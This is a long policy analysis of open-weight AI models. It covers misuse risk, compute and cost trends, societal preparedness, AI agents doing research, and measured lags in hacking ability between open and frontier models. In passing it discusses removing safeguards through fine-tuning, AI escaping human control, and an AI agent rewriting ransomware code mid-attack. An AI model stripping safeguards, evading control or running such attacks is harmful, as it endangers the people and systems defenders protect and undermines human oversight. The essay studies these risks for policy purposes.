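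Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, replies that people overestimate the power to revoke access. A closed developer can cut off only its own customers, and Krikorian says the attackers people fear were never customers. Many developers of the strongest open models are also outside Washington's reach. This argument is convincing once an equally capable open model exists, because an attacker banned from a closed service can switch to it. It does not justify publishing the first such model, because until then attackers can get that ability only from a company that can refuse them.

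### Who can run a large open model

Free model weights are of little use to someone who cannot run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, and holding them in memory takes 18 H100 chips, which would have cost more than $500,000 in 2025. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure or computing, which 27% named.

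People can instead rent a large model from one of several competing hosts, or run a smaller one themselves. Mozilla found that, on a general index of ability, the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below. Customers who rent give up some of the privacy and independence that made open weights attractive, though they can switch hosts if they lose one.

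The cost of hardware matters most for the argument about concentrated power. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will reduce the dominance of the companies that supply chips and computing. Open weights may therefore shift power from model developers to the companies that own the hardware, unless decentralised training and cheaper hardware weaken those companies too.

### Stronger models and where to stop

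A low marginal risk today is weak evidence that a more capable model will also add little risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with improved reasoning. If users can still bypass such a model's safeguards, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards further. The framework therefore calls for reassessment after release when specified changes occur.

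New assessments still need the kind of fixed threshold that Petropoulos and colleagues want. If each new model adds only 5% to the harm possible with the previous one, the possible harm after 20 releases will be more than two and a half times its original level.

Supporters of openness disagree about whether any model would be too dangerous to publish. Tang wants the frontier itself to stay accessible, and Prime Intellect's stated goal of "open superintelligence" sets no obvious limit on what to release. Krikorian opposes bans because they would not deter criminals and would leave everyone else unfamiliar with the technology. He would rather build open safeguards and detection tools. The letter's signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks" but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and they name no level of danger at which a developer should withhold a model. Waiting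 for demonstrated harm is a weak rule because nobody can undo the release once the harm appears.

Others accept specific limits. Kapoor and colleagues support a crackdown on distributing models tailored to make fake sexual images of people. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves its most intensive testing, plus outside audits and continued monitoring, for open models that surpass the best closed ones. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though their businesses depend on closed models.

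Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. In a reply published by the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He conceded that such testing would work only if it were global, which would require China's agreement.

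## The case for preparing society instead of relying on restriction

Even a global testing rule would have to cover more developers each year as training became cheaper. Some researchers therefore see restriction mainly as a way to gain time, which governments and companies should use to protect whatever attackers might target with AI.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made this case in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, which keeps moving, and policies aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack the power grid. Controls on large data centres suit the first aim because frontier training keeps needing more chips, but they suit the second badly because the cost of reproducing a fixed ability keeps falling.

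Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner expects that a permanent attempt to keep dangerous AI from terrorists would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

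Governments have partly moved towards this view. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged executives to prepare for AI-assisted attacks within months, not years. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets the appeal as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities away from malicious users.

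### Why leaders meet new dangers first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain where the time to prepare comes from. They describe a model's performance, $p$, as a function of the money its developer invests in training, $i$:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

The function $f_h$ converts money into operations at current hardware prices, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance with current algorithms. Both improve over time, with two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move ahead while others reach the performance those spenders had before.

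Suppose it costs $1 billion today to train a model with a given ability, and better algorithms cut that cost by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite.

| Years from now | Cost of the same ability | What $1 billion buys, in today's computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1× |
| 2 | $111 million | 9× |
| 4 | $12 million | 81× |
| 6 | $1.4 million | 729× |
| 8 | $150,000 | 6,561× |

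In this illustration, a company with $10 million waits a little over four years for the ability. By then the leader can train with the equivalent of 100 times the computation the ability first required. The leader has also had four years to learn what the ability makes possible, warn governments and use stronger models to build defences. Pilz and colleagues call this interval the critical period.

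The leader's advantage can shrink because some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds little accuracy. The calculation also assumes that people use only models they trained themselves. If the leader publishes its weights or someone steals them, the critical period ends at once. When a rival with a comparable budget releases an open-weight model, everyone else can use it without waiting until they can train their own, which is why the real interval has recently been closer to months than to four years.

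### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". For a particular dangerous ability, the buffer starts when people can clearly see the ability coming and ends when attackers can easily get it. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner or by delaying wide release. Toner favours limited measures to delay release.

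Forecasting has worked reasonably well for programming, which is closely related to hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that in early 2025 researchers predicted scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% by then, and Anthropic later reported 93% for its Mythos model. In biology, OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

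A forecast is only useful if someone acts on it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these actions by when they take effect. Society can make a harmful use of AI harder to attempt, stop the attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For an attack on a hospital's computers, that could mean catching intruders early, repairing the software they would exploit, and keeping backup power.

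### Who would have to act, and how long it takes

Software repair is the most urgent of the proposed preparations. A company or volunteer maintainer has to write a patch to fix the flaw, and every organisation that uses the software then has to install it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by its Mythos Preview model. Installation adds to the delay. For flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers already exploit, Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* puts the median time to full resolution at 43 days, up from 32. On average, attackers begin exploiting a flaw less than a day after its public disclosure.

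Companies that make synthetic DNA would check orders for dangerous sequences to guard against biological attacks. Any company can start checking on its own, but a customer it refuses can try another, so complete coverage depends on legislation in every country with a supplier. Pilz and colleagues would also consider controls on laboratory equipment.

Health agencies, hospitals and laboratories would have to expand disease surveillance to notice outbreaks early. Toner also proposes stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, a universal flu vaccine and factories that can quickly increase production. Toner gives no timetable, but some of these measures would take far longer than others. A government can stockpile masks in months, whereas researchers have pursued a universal flu vaccine for decades. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally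 fast, took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genome to authorisation.

The organisations that run power, water, hospitals and communications are responsible for incident response, with help from national cyber agencies. Bernardi and colleagues suggest rehearsing how to restart a power grid and installing spare systems. Teams can write and rehearse a plan within months, but installing spare systems takes longer. They need the plan before an attack begins because AI-run attacks can adapt quickly. Aspen Digital describes an AI agent that rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds during a ransomware operation.

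### Whether the window is long enough

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, is the best trial so far of giving defenders a head start. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and let about 50 partners use it to look for flaws in important software. Within weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own products.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found flaws much faster than they were repaired. By 22 May it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Many reports were recent, and some patches may have gone uncounted, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. In November the security company VulnCheck analysed Anthropic's public record. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in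 open-source software, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

That count leaves out much of the benefit. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, while partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products quietly. Companies that control their code can fix it quickly. For example, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The shortage is therefore mostly of people to check and repair volunteer-run software, and money could ease it.

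Society may have little time to prepare. SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from an American think tank, warns that attackers have stronger incentives to automate than defenders and face fewer obstacles. Bernardi and colleagues give smoking as an example of slow adaptation, since societies took decades to act after its dangers were widely understood. Toner concedes that very fast progress, with several new threats arriving in a few years, could overwhelm a strategy of preparing society.

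Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think the shortage of time counts against restriction rather than for it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that restriction gains a few months at most and relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough in cheap training could undo it and leave society facing the danger unprepared.

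Even a delay of a few months can be valuable, depending on the task. Six months is more than four times the median repair time for a flaw that attackers already exploit, so such a delay could prevent many cyberattacks if someone pays for the repairs. It would do little for a vaccine that takes years to develop.

Developers of open models can provide a delay too. The Chinese company Z.ai let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, bases the decision to release partly on how prepared society is, so the same model could be acceptable to publish in a well-defended society but too dangerous in a poorly defended one. This is sensible for one country, but anyone in the world can download the weights, so the decision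 would have to be based on the least prepared country.

Developers would also need to know how well prepared a society is. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure this, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

### Harms that are hard to defend against

A better model may not help defenders if an attack is much easier than its remedy. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a fairly weak biological model, for which even a much stronger model might not find a cure. They think governments may have to limit the spread of abilities that favour attackers this heavily, and should prepare the means to do so.

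Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack takes more than knowledge, because the attacker also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master practical skills that are hard to learn from instructions. Governments can make those steps harder now, whether or not the attacker uses AI. This is a good reason to start with DNA screening. The argument is weaker for an attacker who already has a laboratory and the skills, or for a disease that could spread widely after one successful attack.

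Preparation is weakest against an AI that escapes human control, the danger that most concerns Scher and colleagues. Toner excludes that risk from the argument because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than people. Pilz and colleagues add that defenders could not rely on a model they cannot control, and that cheaper training would let more developers create such a model.

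### Defenders without access

A head start helps only the defenders who receive it. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, says a six-month lag could become "a window for defenders to prepare". But Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) finds that most decision-makers, apart from the few with access to the strongest models, lack the data, tools or networks to prepare for the next crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan worry particularly about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

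The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since allowed more vetted security teams to use its models with fewer safeguards. Defenders may also manage without the best model. Aspen Digital cites the engineer Niels Provos, who reproduced some of Mythos's findings by connecting models already on sale to suitable tools and organising their work.

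But a small hospital with a powerful model would still need someone who could tell a real flaw from a false alarm. Aspen Digital therefore wants the US government to distribute training and worked examples along with the models.

Building resilience requires many institutions to act together, which Kapoor and Narayanan accept is the main political weakness of their approach. A president can restrict a company with one order, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Governments have underinvested in it, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restriction could worsen this underinvestment by diverting money and political attention. Özcan and colleagues would combine investment in resilience with safety requirements for powerful open releases.

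### The factual questions behind the three views

People who favour restriction, openness or preparation disagree about facts and also differ in what they value, especially in how much they fear concentrated power.

Whether governments can rely on restriction depends partly on who can build a dangerous model. If only companies with billions of dollars can, governments can supervise the few developers involved, but if small groups can do it by adapting someone else's model, there will be too many to supervise. How quickly abilities spread also matters, because it determines how much time defenders have and whether withholding one model achieves anything before an equivalent appears.

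Restriction also depends on whether developers can spread the training of large models beyond inspectors' reach. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Heim and Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, even if it is split across several sites, so governments could still track them. According to the article, reinforcement learning may change this because it needs less frequent communication between chips.

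Developers could publish powerful models with much less risk if safeguards survived copying and fine-tuning, but if outsiders can easily remove them, a release gives attackers everything the model can do. This matters most if attackers gain more than defenders from the same ability, and whether they do may differ between software and biology. The choice between the three views depends on which controls would still work once many people could build and run capable models.

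## What small groups can build, and what it costs

The number of groups that could train a dangerous model depends on what a given budget buys and what they start with. Some groups train a model from scratch, beginning with random weights, while others download an open-weight model and change it, which costs far less.

### Training from scratch on four budgets

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, free software that one person can use to train a small chatbot. In January 2026 he reported training a model that matched GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019, on a standard collection of tests. The run took three hours on eight rented H100 chips and cost about $73. He estimates that OpenAI's original run cost roughly $43,000. GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs but could not reliably follow instructions, so a model that an individual trains from scratch is useful for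 little beyond learning how models work.

A small company can go much further. Arcee AI, an American start-up with about 30 employees, built Trinity Large, the 400-billion-parameter model trained with one twenty-ninth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Arcee used 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are newer than the H100, for 33 days. It said the whole effort cost $20 million, including salaries, data and the smaller models it trained first. It also reported that the base model roughly matched Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's model from the year before.

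Universities and public bodies often do not need to rent computers. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and published it in September 2025. Mozilla praises the project for releasing everything: weights, data and training code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and took about 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would have cost about $12 million. Apertus did well against other fully open models, particularly in less common languages, but was well behind the frontier. The Allen Institute for AI spent less on Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The institute used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, which it valued at $2.75 million.

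DeepSeek is a well-funded company outside the leading few. For its V3 model, released in December 2024, it reported using 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. V3 competed with the best closed models of its day on many tests, which none of the smaller projects achieved.

| Builder | Model | Chips and time | Cost | Training compute (FLOP) |
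|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | nanochat, GPT-2 level | 8 for 3 hours | $73, rental | Under 10^20 |
| 30-person company | Trinity Large | 2,048 for 33 days | $20 million, whole project | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Public consortium | Apertus 70B | 4,096 for about 60 days | $12 million, if rented | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| Well-funded company | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 for about 57 days | $5.6 million, final run | 3.3 × 10^24 |

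None of these runs reached the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, let alone the 10^26 in the California and New York laws. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP, which would have prohibited all of them except Karpathy's.

### Adapting a model someone else has trained

Training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Fine-tuning is cheap because the model stays the same size while the number of tokens falls from trillions to perhaps tens of millions.

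In early 2025 a team led from Stanford fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 worked solutions to hard problems. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 an hour. The resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. Alibaba had trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token. At the per-chip speed Meta measured for Llama, that training would need 2.4 million H100-hours and cost nearly $5 million, about 350,000 times as much as the Stanford team's run.

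The thousand examples mostly taught the model to work through a problem at length using what it had learned in pre-training, since they were too few to teach it much mathematics. The main limit on cheap adaptation is that it works best when the ability is already present in some form. Adapting a model to help with a task its base model knows nothing about takes far more data and may require repeating part of the pre-training.

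Reinforcement learning costs more than fine-tuning on ready-made examples, because the model must produce many attempts at each problem before the developer can reward the good ones. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on the further training that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1. Prime Intellect used 512 H200 chips for two months to train INTELLECT-3, which it built from one of Z.ai's open models. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $1.5 million.

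The hardware needed to fine-tune a model also depends on its size. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores corrections and running averages alongside every weight. For Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, this comes to 45 terabytes, or the memory of 560 H100s. A builder can avoid most of that by using low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The hardware needed is then closer to the 18 chips required to hold the model. An individual can therefore cheaply adapt a small or medium-sized open model, but changing the largest ones still requires a rented cluster.

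### What a headline cost leaves out

DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the GPU hours of the final training run, at an assumed rental price. The company said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it as though it were the total a group would need to spend to match DeepSeek. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

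Arcee's $20 million total roughly shows how much such figures leave out. The final run used 2,048 chips for a total of about 1.6 million chip-hours. If each chip-hour cost $4, the run cost about $6.5 million, a third of the total. The rest was spent on staff, data, trial runs and smaller models.

Data can be expensive. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data and related costs, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had annual revenue of over $1 billion. Smaller builders avoid much of this expense by using public data sets or text written by other models. The $14 figure for s1 excludes the cost of both the base model and the Google model that wrote the worked solutions.

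The cost of failed runs is harder to estimate because developers seldom publish them. Karpathy's $73 covers one successful run of a recipe that took months of experiments to refine. Anyone can now use that recipe without paying for those experiments, just as anyone can follow the full recipe for Olmo 3.

The right cost estimate for a security assessment therefore depends on what a group is trying to do. The cost of the final training run is a fair guide if the group wants to copy a published method and has people who can make it work. A group that wants a capability nobody has explained how to produce must also pay for the research, which may make the total cost ten or more times higher.

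### How fast a fixed ability becomes cheaper

Better chips and better algorithms both make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement at about 1.3 times a year for chips and three times a year for algorithms. Algorithmic progress alone would cut the number of H100s needed to train a model from 10,000 in 2022 to about 1,000 two years later. Together, the two trends cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.9 each year.

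The figure for chips is fairly secure, but the one for algorithms is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of twofold to sixfold a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the February 2026 Epoch AI article, guesses about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on how quickly the minimum computation fell among models that reached each level of ability.

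Such estimates rest on few models, and developers often keep their training compute secret. Drawing a line through the models that used the least compute can give badly wrong results when there are only two or three points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless reading of its own data would imply an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a single year. Ho's wide range seems to reflect the evidence better than any single number.

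Prices offer a second kind of evidence, although they concern running a model more than training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. According to Mozilla, the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, became about 60 times cheaper over 45 months, a fall of about threefold a year. Karpathy's figures for training GPT-2, which fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, imply a 2.5-fold drop a year.

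Threefold is thus a reasonable, fairly cautious rate for an example. If the cost of an ability starts at $C_0$ and falls by a factor $r$ each year, its cost after $t$ years is:

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{r^t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{\ln(C_0 / C_t)}{\ln r}$$

For a model that costs $100 million today, the time until it costs $1 million is $\ln 100 / \ln 3 = 4.605 / 1.099$, or about 4.2 years. The answer is sensitive to the rate:

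| Annual fall in cost | Years from $100 million to $1 million | Years from $100 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 3.9-fold | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Estimates of when a small company could reproduce today's $100 million model range from one year to nearly seven years from now. For a hobbyist with $10,000, they range from about two years to 13.

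### Why a real ability may not follow the curve

The calculation assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. It argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that both help more at larger scale. One was the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Citing the same paper, Epoch AI reports that a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design in a tiny run of 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

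If this pattern holds, some of the apparent progress came from companies spending more, and a builder with a small budget will not benefit from all of it. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and its conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000.

Much of the progress may also come from better data, including text generated by stronger models to train weaker ones. Using this text saves a small group money, but only after someone else has paid to develop the stronger model. The saving would stop if nobody let outsiders use such models.

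Developers often tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, so a cheap model may match an expensive one's score but do worse at messier work. A smaller model also has less room to store facts, so tasks that depend on rare technical knowledge may need large models for longer than school mathematics does. Prices do not always fall, either. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its charge for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first increase in list price by an open developer.

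The trend can also speed up. Developers can improve some abilities by letting a model work on a problem for longer, and Barnett warns that this could weaken limits on training compute. An attacker might train a modest model and pay for a lot of running time instead. This would be expensive for most crimes, but an attacker who needs only one good answer could afford it.

### AI agents as research labour

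Few people know how to keep a large training run stable or find a hidden mistake that has ruined it, and the leading companies pay them very well. AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks with limited supervision, now do some of this work.

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks from staff without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

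The agents' skill is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). They also need help on longer work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

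This labour is expensive. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. The median comes to $600,000 a year over 250 working days, part of which pays for failed attempts. In mid-August the median was just over $600 a day, and Emberson finds that use is doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

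Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work was automated. Claude had not fully automated any of the work measured, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

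A company's model rating its own contribution is weak evidence for the exact percentage, but there is better evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. METR, an independent evaluator, calculated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. As The Rundown AI points out, METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

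### Whether agents help outsiders or leaders more

Small groups lack specialists in troubleshooting experiments, which is the kind of expertise agents supply most readily. At OpenAI, researchers used to bring broken experiments to specialists during office hours. Staff report that agents are now very good at this work. Attendance at several teams' sessions fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. An agent that can diagnose a failed training run may be worth more to a five-person start-up, which never had such specialists, than to OpenAI.

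Five researchers who used agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher would spend $3 million a year, more than the Allen Institute's figure for training Olmo 3. They could spend less by using cheaper models. They would also have to wait for the best models, because leading companies use new models internally before selling access.

Leading developers also own the chips. Agents make code and ideas easier to produce, but they cannot remove the need for computing power to run experiments. Experiments therefore become the scarce part of research, and OpenAI expects that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances had needed a great deal of computing power to develop and test.

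If chips improve 1.3-fold and algorithms threefold each year, an outsider with a fixed budget can train with the equivalent of 3.9 times as much computation each year as the year before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a leader with the same algorithms gains about 15-fold. After two years, the outsider has the equivalent of about 15 times the computation it started with, and the leader about 225 times.

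On these numbers, agents probably widen the gap between the leading AI companies and outsiders, because the companies with the most chips can run the most agents and test the most ideas. But agents also help outsiders reach any given level of capability sooner, and for terrorism and cybercrime that matters more than the gap.

### Who builds the strongest open models

Millions of people can possess a capable AI model, but almost none of them could have made it, a difference that debates about open AI often miss. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, which raised more than $500 million when it sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

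These developers are small only compared with the American leaders. Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026) found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But they employ large research teams and can afford computing clusters far beyond the reach of a university department or a start-up such as Arcee. They also learn from the leaders. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which rivals work out how a frontier company made an advance and then reproduce it, partly through distillation.

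The supply of new, powerful open models therefore depends on a fairly small number of companies, which governments can influence. If those companies stopped publishing, people could still adapt existing models, but anything they trained from scratch would for some time look more like Trinity Large or Apertus than Kimi K3. Falling costs would gradually ease this limit. At a threefold fall each year, what costs $1.6 billion today would cost $20 million in four years, provided the trend holds at that scale and small companies can still rent the chips.

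## How quickly frontier abilities reach models anyone can download

Companies that publish strong open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading AI companies by about two to seven months, according to estimates for 2026. The estimates differ largely because researchers test different things and count different dates.

### How to measure a lag

To measure a lag, a researcher scores an open-weight model on a test and finds the first closed-weight model that scored at least as high. The researcher then counts the days from the closed model's release to the publication of the open model's weights.

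Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but by then 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached its score. Both figures are correct, and they measure different things:

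$$L_{\text{release}} = t_{\text{open}} - t_{\text{closed}} = 64 \text{ days}, \qquad L_{\text{today}} = t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{closed}} = 93 \text{ days}$$

Here $t_{\text{closed}}$ is the day a public closed model first matched the open model's score. The lag at release is the time defenders had while the ability was available only through closed services. In this case it was three weeks longer than the 43 days organisations typically take to fix a flaw attackers already exploit. The lag today is how far behind people are if they can use only open models, and it grows by a day every day until a developer publishes a better one.

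The lag grows between releases, so its average over all days is longer than its average over release days. If a new best open model came out every 90 days, each time 64 days behind the frontier, the lag would grow from 64 to 154 days before the next release and average 109 days.

The lag is still unknown for ability levels that open models have not reached. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with a score of 368, and no open model had matched it. A study that counts only completed catch-ups can therefore underestimate the lag just after closed models have jumped ahead.

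By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. By these figures, the gap has not narrowed steadily since 2024.

### Britain's study of hacking ability

A general index reveals little about any particular danger. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the lag in hacking ability. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways.

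The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Of these, 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens on each. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

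The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2.

From these results, AISI estimated that open models lag the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not itself at the frontier, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was longer than seven months.

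The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though repetition helps only if the model can sometimes succeed. AISI ran the open models on other providers' computers, so its actual costs may have differed.

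The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The study covers only hacking, and its results cannot be applied to biology.

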